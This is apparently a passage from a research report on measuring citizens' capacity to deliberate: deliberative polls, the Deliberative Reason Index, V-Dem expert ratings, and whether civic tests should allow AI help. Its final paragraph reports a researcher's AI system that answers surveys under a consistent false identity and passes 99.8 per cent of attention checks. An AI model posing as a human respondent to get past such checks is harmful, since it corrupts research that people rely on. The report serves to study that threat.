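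The models dated from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. The finding about measurement would still hold, because AQuA gave nearly the same score to two sets of discussions that differed greatly in what they achieved. If citizens began to take their contributions from AI systems, AQuA could miss a similar loss of shared reasoning. The DRI might detect it, but participants must answer questions before and after a discussion, so researchers cannot calculate it from an archive of old speeches.

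## What do deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies reveal about citizens' capacity?

A *mini-public* is a group of citizens chosen by lot to learn about an issue and discuss it. Researchers can question the participants before and after the discussion. In the best-studied events, participants changed their minds on contested policies, and their preferences usually came to fit their reasons more closely. Organisers rarely run the same event twice, and nobody recorded how well ordinary people argued about politics in 1970, so the results don't show whether the public is getting better or worse at deliberating.

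### How the events work

The American political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the steps:

1. Organisers draw a random sample of the public and survey those people before giving them any information.
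2. Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee whose members hold opposing views checks it first.
3. Participants meet, usually over a long weekend, in small groups that the organisers put together at random. Moderators try to cover the arguments on both sides and keep their own opinions to themselves.
4. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts with differing views.
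5. Participants answer the first questionnaire again in private.
6. Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without attending or seeing the briefing.

The control group helps researchers separate the effect of the event from the effect of that week's news. The discussion also seems to matter. In earlier polls that tested parts of the event separately, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all.

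A citizens' assembly usually lasts longer than a deliberative poll and ends with a joint recommendation. British Columbia's assembly on electoral reform, for example, had about 160 members who met over successive weekends. Having to agree can make it harder to tell what individual members think. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) describes how members in British Columbia came under pressure towards the end to join a consensus because it would give them more influence on the coming referendum. A member who switched sides then may have been persuaded by the arguments or may have been acting tactically. Deliberative polls avoid this problem because the group doesn't have to decide anything.

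### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States met in Dallas for a long weekend, and all but three stayed to the end. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited them from its standing survey panel, along with a control group of 844. In groups of about 13, participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Before and after the event, they rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

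Fishkin and colleagues concentrated on 26 proposals that had sharply divided the parties. These are some of the largest changes:

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to come back | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
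| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |

The control group hardly changed. Compared with that group, Democratic and Republican participants moved significantly closer together, or ended up on the same side, on 20 of the 26 proposals. They also rated the other party more warmly. Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' average rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35.

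On all 26 proposals, participants who had started at 0 or 10 moved significantly further towards the middle than their counterparts in the control group. The comparison with the control group is necessary because someone at the end of a scale can only move inwards.

These results show that people were willing to revise their views, which is part of deliberative capacity, but not that the new views were better thought out. Niemeyer and colleagues note that opinions can also change for reasons that have little to do with deliberation, as when members of a group push one another to extremes. The parties mostly moved closer together, so that explanation is unlikely here. A consistent political slant in the briefing would not explain the whole pattern, because participants moved to the left on four of the five issues and to the right on the economy.

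### What lasted

Most of the changes in opinion faded. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined the answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but had risen to 4.01 ten months later. Across all five issues, the change remaining after ten months was no longer clearly different from the control group's.

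Political engagement lasted better. Right after the event, participants were no more likely than before to know which party controlled the House and which the Senate, a topic they had not discussed there. Ten months later, more of them knew. They also followed the election campaign more closely than the control group did and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to. Fishkin and colleagues conclude that the weekend awakened an interest in politics, and that participants then kept learning on their own.

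The voting results are the most striking and the hardest to interpret. In October 2020, 59.5 per cent of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3 per cent for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6 and 40.8 per cent of the control group. Part of that difference probably existed before the event. Participants were already 0.33 points more liberal than the control group, and the share with no education beyond high school was 11 percentage points lower. Randomly splitting a single pool of people would almost never produce an education gap that large.

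The researchers tried to allow for such differences by using the control group to predict participants' votes from what each had said before the event. The predictions were about right for most participants but underestimated support for Biden among those near the middle of the policy scale. In a separate analysis, the researchers estimated that opinion changes over the weekend had raised the probability of a Biden vote by about 2 percentage points, far less than the raw difference between the groups.

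### Do people's reasons fit their conclusions?

The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) measures how well people connect their views to their reasons, which changes of opinion don't show. It compares how far people agree on considerations about an issue with how far they agree on policies. Its survey usually lists 20 to 40 considerations. In an Australian citizens' jury on a road through the Daintree rainforest, one consideration was that erosion from the road was damaging coral reefs. The policies ranged from paving the road to closing it.

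Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each rank five considerations about the tram by importance, then rank four policies: building the whole line with the loan, building half from reserves, building a ring road instead, and building nothing. The table shows how strongly each pair's answers correlate, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. Their views on the considerations don't change during the discussion.

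| Pair | Considerations | Policies before | Gap before | Policies after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Ana and Carla | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.0 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Ben and Carla | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Average gap | | | 0.57 | | 0.03 |

At first Ben shares most of Ana's reasons but ranks the policies much as Carla does, perhaps because his party opposes the tram. During the discussion he realises that his reasons favour building something, and he moves "build nothing" from second place to last. This reduces the average gap, and the index, which is 1 minus twice that gap, rises from −0.13 to 0.93.

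A high score doesn't mean people have their facts right. Three people who all believed the tram would cost nothing could score close to 1. The score also depends on who is in the group. *Deliberative reason index*, a chapter on the method, calls it "an emergent group-level property". Ben's consistency is measured against the other people in his group, so the DRI is poorly suited to following one person over many years.

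### Nineteen forums, before and after

Niemeyer and colleagues calculated the index for 19 forums, most of them mini-publics, and two control groups. It rose in 16 of the 19.

| Group | People in the analysis | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daintree road | 12 | −0.07 | 0.49 |
| Uppsala, Sweden: briefing on how to deliberate | 22 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Uppsala: participants set their own rules and had mindfulness training | 26 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
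| Uppsala: control group | 20 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Australian jury on genome editing | 17 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Genome editing: control group | 19 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Simple average of the 19 forums | 387 in total | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The Uppsala control group's score fell by 0.12 although its members had not deliberated. That change is almost as large as the average gain of 0.15, so a result from one small group is weak evidence. The overall pattern is much stronger evidence, because 16 or more rises out of 19 would happen by chance only about once in 450 times. But the analysis covers only 387 of the 722 participants. If people who lost interest were less likely to complete both surveys, the true gain was smaller.

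How organisers ran the event made a large difference. The index rose by an average of 0.20 in the 11 forums where participants worked out their own rules for the discussion, and by 0.06 in the other eight. The two sets of forums also differed in topic and length, but Niemeyer and colleagues found that this kind of group building was still linked to higher scores after they allowed for other features.

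### What a starting score and a gain could show

If organisers repeated an event every few years with new participants, each group's starting scores would reflect the capacity they already had, and their gains would show how well they responded to good conditions.

Suppose a forum's index rises from 0.30 to 0.45 over a weekend in 2027. If it rises from 0.15 to 0.45 in 2037, participants arrived less prepared but caught up by the end. They may have been out of practice or paying less attention, but could still reason well with time and help. A rise from 0.15 to only 0.20 would be a more worrying sign of erosion, because good conditions would no longer make up the loss. If AI use had improved people's judgment, the 2037 starting score might be above 0.30.

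A low starting score can also have causes outside the participants. Niemeyer and colleagues attribute the Daintree jury's starting score of −0.07 to misleading claims from both environmental and pro-development campaigners, which had polarised people who agreed on many of the underlying considerations. A more misleading campaign in 2037 could therefore lower the starting score even if people's abilities were unchanged.

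### Hundreds of events, but no time series

The OECD's database of deliberative events listed nearly 300 in 2020 and more than 700 by 2023. It records details such as each event's topic, organiser, number of participants, recruitment method and duration. Researchers can use it to study the spread of mini-publics, but it doesn't include comparable scores for what participants could do before and after.

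Even with such scores, differences between events could hide a trend. The 19 forums lasted between one and four days and covered subjects from a bridge to the storage of human tissue for research. A second America in One Room, in 2021, met online and dealt with climate and energy. Comparing the 2019 and 2021 results would mix any change in the public with the effects of a different topic and setting.

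Another problem with the DRI is that researchers write a new set of statements for each topic. Flechtner (2025), in *Automatic generation of DRI Statements*, explains that researchers traditionally draw the statements from long interviews and media coverage, with no standard procedure. If they leave out a consideration that matters to participants, the participants may change their policy rankings for a good reason that the survey misses. Niemeyer and colleagues say that scores are strictly comparable only when groups answer the same survey.

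Starting DRI scores in the 19 forums had a standard deviation of 0.14. If researchers compared ten such events from one decade with ten from the next, the smallest change they could detect would be about 0.17, which is more than the average gain from taking part. Detecting a fall of 0.05 would take about 120 events per decade. The OECD lists enough events for that, but few of them have a DRI score.

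### Do volunteers and moderators flatter the result?

Critics can object that mini-publics attract unusually keen citizens and then give them help they would not normally have. People are free to refuse an invitation, and some leave early. In one forum on climate change, the strongest sceptics walked out once they realised that their views would not prevail, and the index for the remaining group improved. What organisers promise can also affect who comes. In Uppsala, people who mainly wanted to affect policy were less willing to take part because the event was unlikely to do so.

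The evidence from America in One Room is more reassuring. Before the event, participants and the control group did not differ significantly on five of seven questions about general political knowledge. They also gave nearly identical answers about whether people who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons. But both groups had joined a survey panel, so they may have been more interested in politics than the average voter.

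Volunteers distort a trend only if the gap between their scores and the public's changes. Suppose people who accept an invitation score 0.3 SD above the public average in 2027. Ten years later, fewer people accept, and those who do score 0.5 SD above that year's public average. If the public average had fallen by 0.2 SD over the decade, the volunteers' average score would not show it.

Moderators can affect how much participants gain but not their starting score, because participants answer the first survey before they meet. More than 90 per cent of participants in Dallas strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group with personal views. But even a neutral moderator helps by raising arguments that the group has missed. The final score therefore reflects what people can do with that support, and is probably higher than it would be after everyday conversation.

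### A mini-public that organisers could repeat

To measure change in the public, organisers would have to keep the event as constant as they could:

| Feature | Rule for each round |
|---|---|
| Topics | Use two, and carry one over to the next round |
| Questions | Keep the considerations and policies for the carried-over topic unchanged |
| Briefing | Keep the length and difficulty the same, and replace only outdated facts |
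| Recruitment | Use the same sampling method and payment, and record who refuses |
| Control group | Choose it at random from people who have agreed to attend |
| Discussion | Keep the group size, hours and moderators' instructions the same |
| Phones and AI tools | Apply the same rules before and during the event |

The carried-over topic serves the same purpose as anchor questions in a school test. Replacing one topic each time would keep the whole event from becoming dated. Organisers could invite the control group to a later event, so that both groups contained only people willing to come. They should also put a few of the same questions to people who decline the invitation, to see whether volunteers are becoming less typical. If organisers recorded the discussions, coders could later score speeches from several rounds in mixed order, as they can with parliamentary debates.

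Each round would need to be about as large as America in One Room. On measures that score each person separately, such as a knowledge test, the smallest detectable change in starting scores between two rounds of 523 people would be about 0.17 standard deviations (SD). After the discussion, members of the same group are more alike, which makes a change in final scores harder to detect. If 5% of the variation lay between groups, the smallest detectable change would be about 0.22 SD.

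The 2019 event is one of the best baselines from before chatbots, because it had a national sample, a control group and detailed questions. But its organisers chose proposals that presidential candidates and other policymakers were debating at the time, and voters in 2027 may find some of them unfamiliar or out of date. So repeating the event would give a usable comparison only on the proposals that are still being debated.

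## What do expert ratings of national deliberation measure?

Expert ratings cover nearly every country for every year since 1900, whereas a deliberative poll reaches a few hundred people and is seldom repeated. The best-known ratings come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, which asks scholars and other specialists how a country's politics worked in a given year. More countries' V-Dem deliberation scores fell than rose between 2015 and 2025. But the score mostly reflects how political leaders argue and consult, so it is weak evidence about whether citizens can judge for themselves.

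### Five questions about policy debates

V-Dem asks its experts five questions about what happens when a country is considering important policy changes.

| Question | Lowest answer | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoned justification: do political elites give public reasons for their positions? | 0: they only dictate what should happen | 3: they give several reasons, or one that is complex and complete |
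| Common good: do elites appeal to it? | 0: rarely or never | 4: almost always |
| Counterarguments: do elites acknowledge and respect them? | 0: elites forbid or punish them | 5: elites value them and often change their position |
| Range of consultation: whom do elites consult? | 0: a leader or tiny group decides alone | 5: elites from nearly all parties and relevant parts of society |
| Engaged society: how wide and independent is public discussion? | 0: the authorities almost never allow it | 5: many groups and ordinary people discuss major policies freely |

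Three of the questions resemble codes in the Discourse Quality Index, but a V-Dem expert rates a whole country in a given year instead of a single speech. The scales also differ in places. V-Dem's experts give an illogical or false reason only a 1 for justification, whereas coders using the Discourse Quality Index ignore whether a claim is true.

Four of the five questions are about elites. Our World in Data's *Deliberative political institutions index (central estimate)* (2026) reproduces V-Dem's description of the principle behind the questions, which calls for respectful dialogue at all levels among "informed and competent participants". But none of the questions covers how informed or competent ordinary participants are. The question on engaged society is about how many people take part and how freely, so a country could get the top answer even if its citizens argued often but poorly.

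### Strict experts and lenient ones

Two experts may see the same conduct and choose different answers. V-Dem's statistical model gives each expert their own cut-offs between adjacent answers. Suppose a country's true level of justification is 0.5 on an underlying scale. A strict expert's cut-offs are at −1, 0 and 1, so the country passes two and gets a 2. A lenient expert's cut-offs are at −1.5, −0.6 and 0.3, so the country passes all three and gets a 3.

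To estimate the cut-offs, V-Dem also has experts rate descriptions of hypothetical countries, and many experts rate several real countries. If the strict expert gives a hypothetical country a 2 and the lenient one gives it a 3, the gap must come from the experts, because both read the same description. The hypothetical countries serve the same purpose as anchor questions in a school test. According to Our World in Data's *Electoral democracy index*, the model also uses experts' personal details and their stated confidence in each answer. V-Dem has found only limited bias, mainly that experts from a country tend to rate it more strictly.

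The model produces a best estimate and a range of uncertainty for each question. A second step combines the five estimates into the deliberative component, which runs from 0 to 1.

### The deliberative democracy index

V-Dem publishes a separate deliberative democracy index, which also takes account of elections. If E is a country's score for electoral democracy and D is its deliberative component, the formula is

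index = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × D + 0.5 × E^1.585 × D

The exponent reduces middling electoral scores, so an E of 0.5 counts as only 0.33. The last term raises the scores of countries that do well on both elections and deliberation. A country with perfect elections and no deliberation would get 0.25, and so would one with perfect deliberation and no elections.

The index can therefore change because of elections alone. If E falls from 0.9 to 0.7 while D stays at 0.8, the index drops from 0.75 to 0.57. The deliberative component, D, is better for tracking deliberation over time.

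### Falling in 26 countries, rising in 11

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compares each country's score with its score ten years earlier. It counts a change only if it is at least 0.05 and the uncertainty intervals for the two years do not overlap.

| Period | Countries where deliberation improved | Countries where it worsened |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 to 2000 | 41 | 9 |
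| 2015 to 2025 | 11 | 26 |

The reversal is large, but 142 of the 179 countries in the latest data had no change between 2015 and 2025 that met the test. Some of them may still have changed, because the test is hard to pass where experts are unsure. If the intervals extend one SD to each side, the score of a country with an SD of 0.12 in both years has to change by 0.24 to count.

Norway and Slovakia are both European democracies, but their scores are far apart. The table gives 2025 scores for these two and three other countries. The intervals are approximate, extending about two standard deviations to each side and cut off at 1.

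| Country | Deliberative component | SD | Approximate 95% interval | Electoral democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 0.99 | 0.018 | 0.95 to 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Sierra Leone | 0.90 | 0.066 | 0.77 to 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Libya | 0.84 | 0.093 | 0.66 to 1.00 | 0.19 |
| United States | 0.61 | 0.126 | 0.36 to 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Slovakia | 0.37 | 0.123 | 0.13 to 0.61 | 0.73 |

Norway clearly scores higher than Slovakia, but the United States may not, because the gap of 0.24 between the United States and Slovakia is only about 1.4 times its standard error. Norway's score is the highest in the world and has almost no room to rise.

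Sierra Leone has the same score as Finland. Libya, which rival governments have divided for years, has the same score as Estonia. These scores may accurately describe how elites in those countries argue and consult, but they don't show that Libyans are better at weighing a political argument than Slovaks.

### A country whose leaders argue well

Suppose a government wants to borrow for a national rail programme. Ministers publish several complete reasons for the plan, appeal to the common good and respectfully answer the opposition's objections. They consult every party, the unions and employers. Newspapers and neighbourhood groups discuss the plan freely. An expert gives the country high marks on all five questions in 2025.

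Over the next ten years, many citizens start asking an AI system which side is right and stop working through the arguments themselves. The average unaided score on a reasoning test falls from 500 to 470, or 0.3 SD. The ministers behave as before. The expert therefore gives the same five answers in 2035, and the deliberative component does not change.

The rating could even rise if people used AI systems to find things to say. More of them might join the discussion, and an expert might then raise the mark for engaged society from 4 to 5. Ministers could also use AI to write fuller justifications.

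Conversely, a ruler who takes power in a coup might ban criticism and consult nobody. The score would then collapse within a year, even though citizens could reason as well as they did before the coup.

Weaker judgment among citizens might still lower the score eventually, because leaders have less reason to argue well if they no longer expect voters to notice bad arguments. But the score could fall many years after citizens' judgment weakened, and the fall would look the same as one caused by a new party or a censored press.

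### Have the experts become gloomier?

The model corrects for experts who are always strict, but is much less able to correct for a shift in which all experts become stricter at the same time. Suppose most experts in 2015 would have given a 3 to a government that noted its critics' arguments without comment, but by 2025 they saw the same behaviour as disrespectful and gave it a 2. Scores would fall around the world even though governments behaved as before.

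In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng suspect that something like this has affected ratings of democracy in general. They looked at indicators that need less judgment, such as how well governments do in elections, and found little sign of a global decline in democracy over the past decade. They consider two explanations for the gap between these indicators and expert ratings. Leaders may have switched to subtler methods that the indicators miss, or constant news about threats to democracy may have made experts quicker to see them. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* notes that Little and Meng are open to both but lean towards the second. Little and Meng acknowledge that they cannot rule out a decline that only expert judgment would detect.

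V-Dem's researchers replied that the answer depends on how democracy is defined, and that counting election results leaves out much of it. They also criticised gaps in Little and Meng's data and questioned the results for particular countries. They tested for growing pessimism by comparing successive releases of V-Dem's data, and reported little evidence that experts kept revising their scores downwards.

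More recent V-Dem data help reconcile the two sides. In a commentary in the 2026 report, four of the project's five principal investigators find that, in countries that still hold elections, average election quality has stayed flat over the last decade while freedom of expression and organisation has declined. Election results could therefore look stable during a real decline in other parts of democracy. The four defend the data but say some of the report's conclusions about the scale of the decline are overstated.

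*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* uses observable facts about countries to estimate the scores that experts would give them. If experts' standards had become stricter, their actual scores should have dropped below these estimates. The paper found no change, or at most a modest decline, in the average level of democracy. Ratings by Freedom House, an American organisation, fitted the observable facts especially poorly.

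Little and Meng (2024) point out in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that both sides accept that some countries have become less democratic. The two sides disagree about the global average and how much of its fall comes from how the experts rate countries.

The dispute is harder to settle for deliberation, because nobody keeps an official count of how often leaders respect a counterargument. Hand-coded parliamentary debates are the nearest substitute. In countries where V-Dem's score has dropped, researchers could check whether coders who don't know the dates of the speeches also find less respect for counterarguments in the later ones. They could also have experts rate the same hypothetical country every few years. A drop in its ratings would mean that the experts' standards had changed.

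### What five experts can miss

V-Dem typically has five or more experts rate each indicator. If individual ratings are typically off by 0.8 of a level and the errors are independent, the average of five is off by about 0.36. But the errors may not be independent, because experts on a country read many of the same newspapers and talk to some of the same people. If half of the variance in their errors is shared, the average of five is off by about 0.62, and using 100 experts would only reduce that to about 0.57.

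V-Dem's experts know their countries well. Nord and colleagues report that 61 per cent were born in or live in the main country they rate, and that they have spent an average of 30 years there. But they are an unusual group. Seventy per cent are men, 77 per cent have a PhD, and their mean age is 51. They may follow parliament closely but know little about how ordinary citizens decide their votes.

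Small samples of experts also make small changes in the score hard to detect. With an SD of 0.126 in each of two years, the minimum detectable change for the United States would be about 0.5, half the scale, if the errors in the two years were unrelated. The real figure should be smaller, because the same experts often rate both years and many of their errors cancel. But if an expert leaves and is replaced by one who tends to give lower ratings, part of the change in the score may come from the replacement.

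Hindsight can also bias ratings of the distant past. V-Dem's experts judged the debates of 1930 decades later, from histories and archives. An expert who knows that a democracy collapsed in 1933 may rate its leaders as less respectful in 1930 than an observer would have at the time.

V-Dem recalculates its scores for all years with each annual release, as it adds experts and corrects data. Scores from different releases are therefore not comparable, so researchers following a trend have to take every year's score from the same release.

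### Experts with chatbots

Experts usually answer V-Dem's questions without supervision, so they could ask an AI system for help. The profile of experts in V-Dem's 2026 report covers their age, gender, education and ties to the country they rate, but not their use of AI. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of crowd workers, who also do paid work online, had used a language model for a text-summarising task. That study had only 44 workers, and a specialist choosing from a short list of answers about her own country has less to gain from a chatbot.

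If many experts consulted the same system, they would share its errors and their ratings would agree more closely. Because the model treats agreement as a sign of reliability, it could then report less uncertainty even as the ratings became less independent. Researchers could look for this in the individual ratings and reliability scores that V-Dem publishes on its *Download the data* (2026) page. A sudden rise in agreement after 2022, especially on questions where experts used to disagree, would be a warning sign, although experts might also agree more because events had made the answers more obvious.

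## Should citizens be tested with or without AI assistance?

Citizens who answer a survey can ask a chatbot for help, as can experts who rate countries, so researchers have to decide whether a test of civic capacity should allow it. A study can measure performance both ways by randomly assigning people to work alone, with an accurate assistant, or with one designed to make mistakes. This is hard to do in a web survey that people take at home, because many respondents already look up answers.

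### The case for testing people alone

The argument for unaided tests has three premises:

1. Citizens who take advice must be able to tell when it is wrong.
2. They may lose access to an assistant, or someone may manipulate what it tells them.
3. Erosion is by definition a loss of unaided skill, so only an unaided test can detect it.

Unaided skill matters partly because people need to check the advice AI gives them, but checking an answer may be easier than working one out. A voter who couldn't draw up a tram budget might still notice that an assistant had left out interest payments. A fall in unaided scores may therefore mean that people have become worse at checking advice, but it doesn't measure that ability directly.

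Losing access to AI for a day would do little harm to someone who has weeks to decide. Manipulation is more serious because it could mislead many voters at once without their noticing.

The point about definition is correct, but it doesn't show that erosion is harmful. People who no longer memorise telephone numbers have lost an ability, but few of them are worse off.

### The case for testing people with their tools

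Supporters of aided tests start from how people actually decide:

1. Citizens vote after consulting newspapers, friends and the internet, so a test without any help measures a situation they seldom face.
2. Remembering an answer matters less when it is easy to find.
3. Using an AI system well, for example by asking a precise question and comparing the answer with another source, is itself a civic skill.

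In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers give the best-known argument for treating tools as part of a person's mind. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believes the museum is at that address even before he looks it up. On this view, taking away his notebook before a test would be like taking away part of his memory.

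But Clark and Chalmers attach conditions. Otto always has the notebook, can consult it easily and trusts it without hesitation. He also accepted the information when he wrote it down, although they are less sure that this is necessary. A voter's own notes on the tram loan would meet all these conditions, but a chatbot's new answer would not meet the last one, because she has never considered it before. The argument therefore supports letting people bring notes to a test more than letting them bring a chatbot.

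Schools faced a similar choice over calculators. In 2003 Aimee Ellington pooled 54 studies and found that using calculators had not held back pupils' mathematical skills. England's main maths exam at 16 still has one paper that bans calculators and two that allow them. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a calculator rarely gives a wrong answer and the pupil still has to decide what to calculate. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) distinguishes between handing a specific task to a tool, as with a calculator, and *cognitive surrender*, which is adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny.

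### A voter whose assistant is usually right

Suppose a voter makes good decisions only when her AI assistant is accurate. She would fail a test without the assistant and pass one with it, but neither result would show what happens when the assistant makes a mistake.

In an experiment close to this case, Shaw and Nave gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. About a third worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

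| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, gives the right answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, gives the wrong answer | 31.5% |

Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer about 80 per cent of the time. Those with access to the chatbot were also 12 points more confident in their answers on a 100-point scale, even though it was wrong about half the time. In a later experiment, paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback did not eliminate the pattern.

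These figures give some support to aided testing. If the chatbot were right 95 per cent of the time, people with access to it would get about 69 per cent of the puzzles right, far more than people working alone. They would still do better than people working alone as long as the chatbot's accuracy was above 36 per cent.

That calculation treats every mistake as equally harmful. In an election, voters' mistakes partly cancel out when they make them independently. If a popular assistant wrongly tells everyone that the tram loan carries no interest, the mistakes all favour the same side. An assistant that is right 95 per cent of the time could therefore still decide a close referendum if it is wrong about a decisive fact.

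In the same experiment, participants who did better on a short test of general reasoning were much less likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. This suggests that checking an AI's answers and working alone take related skills, at least for puzzles. The experiment did not cover civic questions, and it measured reliance on AI during a single session, not whether anyone's ability had declined.

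### Fourteen questions and 24 hours

Research on aided political knowledge began long before chatbots. For *Money, Time, and Political Knowledge*, Prior and Lupia put 14 questions to about 1,200 American adults over the internet before the 2004 election. They randomly assigned people either one minute per question or 24 hours for the whole set, and either no payment or a dollar for each correct answer.

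| Average correct answers (of 14) | One minute per question | 24 hours in total |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| $1 per correct answer | 5.0 | 5.6 |

Payment increased effort, while extra time let people look things up, which Prior and Lupia treat as a separate ability and call *political learning skills*. Different people did well at each. Without payment, extra time raised the average score for people aged 60 or over from 4.6 to 6.3, but hardly changed it for those under 35. After adjusting for education, age and other characteristics, the most politically interested people who were paid answered about 2.3 more questions correctly than the least interested when they had a minute, but only 1.1 more when they had a day.

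Tests of recall therefore understate what some citizens can find out when they need to. But people who were paid and had a day to answer still got only 40 per cent of the questions right, so access to information did not make them well informed. A chatbot would make the search much quicker today, so if researchers repeated the experiment, the result might depend mainly on how many people bothered to use one.

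Smith, Clifford and Jerit (2020) took a less favourable view of letting people look up answers. In one of their experiments, American students answered ten questions online, half after being asked not to use outside sources and half after being told that they could. Of those asked not to, 22 per cent looked something up, and the group averaged 4.6 correct answers. Of those told they could, 72 per cent did, and the average was 6.5. The instruction therefore changed the behaviour of about half the students and the average by 1.9, which implies that looking things up added nearly four correct answers for each student whose behaviour changed.

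When students could look up answers, their scores depended less on their interest in politics and more on how carefully they followed the survey's instructions. Smith and colleagues conclude that allowing lookup makes a knowledge test less valid. Prior and Lupia would expect a different pattern, because they see finding answers as a skill that ordinary tests miss. Both views can be right if the aided score measures something real other than stored knowledge. In that case, researchers should always report aided and unaided scores as separate trends.

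### How many people look up the answers?

Estimates of how many respondents look up answers vary widely with the sample and the method. Clifford and Jerit (2016) found that the share who admitted doing so ranged from single digits among some paid online workers to over 40 per cent in some student samples. Munzert, Ramirez-Ruiz and colleagues (2022), in *Who's cheating on your survey?*, instead used browsing records from members of a German survey panel who had agreed to let software collect them. Over four rounds of questions in 2017, 23 per cent looked up at least one answer, although no more than 12 per cent looked up the answer to any single question.

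Those records also show that counting everyone who leaves the survey page would overstate how many people look up answers. Two thirds of the panel visited another website during at least one survey, but only about a third of those people were looking up answers. Most of the other visits were to email, video, shopping and similar sites.

Munzert and colleagues found that looking up answers made little difference to which kinds of people appeared knowledgeable. That is reassuring for studies that compare people in one year, but a trend depends on the average score. If looking up answers raises a person's score by 3.7 questions out of ten, as Smith and colleagues estimate, and the share of people who do it rises from 10 to 30 per cent, the average rises by about 0.7 questions without anyone knowing more.

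Asking people not to look up answers helps somewhat. In a 2018 pilot for the American National Election Studies, 15 per cent of those who had just received this request looked up the answer to at least one of two obscure questions, compared with 25 per cent of those who had not. Clifford and Jerit found that asking people to pledge not to look up answers worked better than a simple request. Munzert and colleagues detected lookups by fewer than 1 per cent of respondents in an American panel that made such a pledge. They did not assign the pledge at random, however, so other differences between the German and American surveys may explain part of the gap in lookup rates.

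### Down 6 points, or up 8?

Suppose researchers test adults in 2027 and again in 2037. The average score without AI falls from 60 to 54, while the average score with AI rises from 70 to 78.

Supporters of unaided tests would conclude that civic capacity has fallen by 6 points and that losing the assistant now lowers people's scores by 24 points instead of 10. Supporters of aided tests would reply that citizens now score 8 points higher under the conditions in which they vote. Both groups accept these numbers but disagree about which changes matter for a democracy.

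A group with a deliberately faulty assistant would add the missing information. Suppose this group averaged 50 in 2027.

| Group | 2027 | 2037, if people check less well | 2037, if people check better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 60 | 54 | 54 |
| Accurate assistant | 70 | 78 | 78 |
| Faulty assistant | 50 | 30 | 55 |

If the faulty-assistant score fell to 30, people would be catching fewer errors. Those whose assistant misled them on more than 29 per cent of questions would do worse in 2037 than people with an equally unreliable assistant did in 2027. If the score rose to 55, people would have become better at catching errors even though they did worse without an assistant. That would cast doubt on the claim that checking advice takes much the same skill as forming a judgment.

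For the results to be meaningful, all three groups should get the same leaflet and questions. Both should be about an invented town, so that the assistant's false answers don't mislead anyone about a real vote. Some of those answers should contradict the leaflet, so that participants have a way to catch them. Researchers should tell participants in advance, in the same words each time, that the assistant can make mistakes, and give them the correct answers before they leave. Paying for correct answers in every group would help show whether people working alone had lost skill or stopped trying.

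The assistant would also change between tests. An aided score could rise from 70 in 2027 to 78 in 2037 because people had learned to ask better questions or because the newer assistant took less skill to use. Researchers could separate these effects by giving part of the 2037 group the 2027 assistant. If those people scored 71, most of the 8-point gain would have come from the newer assistant.

With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 20 points, the minimum detectable change in one group's average would be about 2.5 points. The minimum detectable change in the gap between two groups would be about 3.5 points, because that estimate combines the errors of four averages. The 6-point fall and the widening gap in the example would both be easy to detect.

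### Who, or what, answered the survey?

The design needs an unaided group that actually works without AI, which researchers can no longer assume online. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) surveyed people on a platform that social scientists often use, and 34 per cent said they had used AI to help answer open-ended questions.

The political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI system that completes surveys by itself while keeping a consistent identity. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, the questions researchers include to catch careless or automated respondents. Westwood calls this a potentially existential threat to unsupervised online research in his abstract, which is reproduced in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025).

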